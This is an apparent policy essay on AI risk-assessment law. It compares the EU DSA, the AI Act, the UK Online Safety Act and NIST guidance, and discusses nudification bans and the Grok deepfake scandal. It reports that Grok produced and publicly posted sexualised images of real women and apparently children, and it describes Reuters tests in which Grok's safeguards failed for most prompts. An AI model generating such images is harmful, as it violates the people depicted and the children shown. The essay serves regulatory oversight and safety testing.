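Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially follows the profile.

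### The regimes compared

| | Trigger | Harms covered | Rating method | Publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Designation; then yearly, and before critical new functions | Illegal content, rights, public debate, well-being | Severity and probability, on the company's own scale | Assessment and audit, with redactions | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Large-scale risks to health, safety, rights and society | Developer's own method | Summary of training data; most other documents go to regulators | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
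| Online Safety Act | Sharing between users, or search; before significant changes | Illegal content; content harmful to children | Four levels | Summary, for the largest services | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| NIST AI 600-1 | None | 12 risks | Organisation's own method | None required | None |

For each of the laws, the higher of any two amounts applies.

### Nudification tools

The EU banned nudification tools through Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment to the AI Act adopted on 8 July 2026. The ban took effect on 2 December. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), it covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million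 or 7% of worldwide turnover.

The ban also applies to systems not built for this purpose if companies put them on the market without reasonable safety measures against such images, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported when negotiators agreed on the text in May. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

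This doesn't oblige an ordinary image service to write a risk assessment, but the provider would find it hard to defend its safeguards without measuring what they miss. "Reasonable" has no numerical threshold, however. OpenAI's Sunburst model let through a forbidden image for 0.52% of hostile sexual prompts, and two lawyers could easily disagree about whether that is good enough. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

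Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

In the UK, creating an intimate image of someone without their consent, or asking for one, has been unlawful since 6 February 2026. The government also announced in December 2025 that it would ban nudification tools.

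### Testing for child abuse imagery

Possessing sexual images of children, including artificial ones, is illegal in the UK. A tester who asks a model for such an image and gets one could therefore be committing a crime, even if the test is meant to stop others from getting one.

Without legal protection, testers have to test indirectly. They can check whether a model produces sexual images of adults and, separately, whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both can probably combine them, but testers can't measure how often its safeguards would prevent this.

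In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise particular AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material, under set conditions. Authorisation is better than a general exemption, which abusers could exploit by claiming to be testers. It should include independent organisations, because otherwise only a model's developer could report its failures.

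### Grok: what happened and how many images it made

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is available as a separate app and as an account on Musk's social network X, where people can address it in public posts. In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Within days, users were telling Grok to undress women and girls in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and on X it posted the results publicly.

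Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that people generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, which took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children and scaled this up to about 23,000. It also estimated that about 3 million of the images, or 65%, were sexualised.

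"At least 23,000" is wrong because 23,000 is the middle of a range, which runs from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. CCDH also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as "sexualised", so some of the images may be legal. It did not examine the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many of the 3 million images were edits of real people's photographs made without their consent.

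The New York Times gave a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women among 4.4 million images posted over nine days. Briefly reports at least 6,700 for 5 and 6 January and attributes the figure to the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics. But Bloomberg had reported about 6,700 an hour, based on a 24-hour analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh. Briefly probably left out "an hour", since Oh's rate amounts to about 160,000 images a day and the New York Times estimate to 200,000.

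The estimates differ by less than a factor of two when expressed per day, and a provider would have had to act on any of them.

### What X and xAI changed

In its first public response, in early January, X said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This treated the problem purely as misuse, but Grok's safeguards had also failed to block the images, and Grok's own account had published them.

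xAI then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

After the changes, Grok still made sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to a Reuters investigation cited in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Reuters' reporters used clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues, and obtained sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. These samples are small, but they are enough to show that the safeguards were failing. The reporters got their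 results from the Grok chatbot, while Grok's public account on X had become much stricter by then.

### The British investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and asked it to explain itself by 9 January, and X met the deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The questions listed in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) include whether X carried out suitable and sufficient risk assessments, took proportionate steps to prevent illegal images, and removed them quickly.

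Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok app for creating illegal images, because the Act covers chatbots only in limited ways. But it has been considering whether xAI broke the rules on age checks for pornography. In February, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, including whether they had used personal data lawfully.

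Digital Policy Alert records that in February Ofcom also announced a two-month "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices. A "low" rating in a risk assessment is much easier to challenge with the results of such an audit.

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the related reporting and complaints duties. It had found that some unverified accounts could access age-restricted pornography on X, a problem unrelated to the Grok reports, which X fixed immediately. Ofcom set aside the questions about children's risk assessments for now, without deciding whether X had complied. By 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding against X.

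### The EU investigation

On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment report before deploying Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised", but it had not found that the report was missing or late.

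Vergnolle found stronger evidence in X's published reports. None of the three annual reports mentioned Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as adequate. The sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with checking users' ages and controlling their access, which would not protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

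Vergnolle examines the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concludes that each of the three versions of Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess. This rejects an argument X might make, that Grok is a separate product from another company. Vergnolle's conclusion seems right at least for the Grok account that replied to posts on X. The editing feature may have arrived too late for some of the annual reports, but the DSA requires a separate assessment before deployment to cover such cases.

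X did not answer the charge in its January statements about users and safeguards. It did not say whether anyone at X had assessed the editing feature before its launch, or why the annual reports left Grok out.

A modest trial would probably have revealed the problem. If 0.5% of the images were sexualised pictures of children, as in CCDH's sample, reviewers would have had a 95% chance of seeing one after looking at about 600 images. The rate in an early trial might have been lower, because many users were copying requests they had seen others make. But adversarial testers could have tried the same edits without waiting for the public. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

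The EU case was still open on 3 December 2026.

### How DALL-E 2's assessment would fare

None of these duties applied to OpenAI in April 2022, and a preview with about 400 users would be far too small to be designated under the DSA today. But the comparison helps anyone who wants to use the DALL-E 2 card as a template.

| | What the card would contribute | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | Descriptions of the risks and safeguards, published on the day of release | Severity and probability, effects in the EU, an independent audit, yearly updates |
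| AI Act, models with systemic risk | An account of outside adversarial testing | Repeatable evaluations with results, and a system for reporting serious incidents |
| Online Safety Act | Evidence about explicit images and harassment | Ratings for all 17 kinds of illegal content, and evidence about British users |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Outside testers, documented limits, staged access | Measured failure rates, and plans for tracking and disclosing incidents |

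The card does have one advantage over X's reports, since its writers at least assessed the image generator.

### Paperwork without safety

Critics can argue that risk assessment duties mainly produce documents. A company writes its own assessment, has a reason to rate its risks low, and can satisfy its lawyers without changing the product. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the published DSA documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir built an AI tool to help people search them.

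X's reports support the objection, and so does Meta's record on scam advertisements, some of which use generated pictures of public figures to promote fake investments. The European Commission writes in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta identified this risk, yet the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta neither properly assessed the risk's severity and probability nor took adequate measures against it. Meta can still contest these findings, but if they stand, users kept losing money to the scams during the four years in which Meta reported the risk.

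Enforcement has also been slow. Neither Grok investigation had led to a fine by early December, 11 months after the images spread. Any fine may also be contested. The EU earlier fined X €120 million under the DSA over transparency, not Grok, and the US government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

X closed a gap in its age checks after Ofcom found it and raised it with the company. This is the clearest case in which a British or EU investigation made X safer. The January restrictions on Grok are weaker evidence that investigations work, because X was also facing public outrage and pressure from several governments, and nobody can say which mattered most.

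The documents are also useful when they are bad. Because X had to publish its reports, Vergnolle could show that Grok was missing from them. Meta's four reports help the Commission argue that the company knew about the scams. Without a duty to write anything down, both companies could more easily claim that they had considered the risks privately. Regulators have also started to pursue companies for poor assessments themselves. Ofcom opened its *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026) in October.

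Regulators could make the paperwork harder to fake by requiring numbers. X's agreement with Ofcom on hate and terrorist content is a partial example. X met its targets for reviewing reports of such content faster, but those targets didn't measure how effectively X removed the material, and Ofcom still had serious concerns about that. For an image service, regulators could require the failure rate on a hidden set of hostile prompts, the share of harmless requests blocked and the number of confirmed victims, and have Ofcom or an auditor repeat part of the test.
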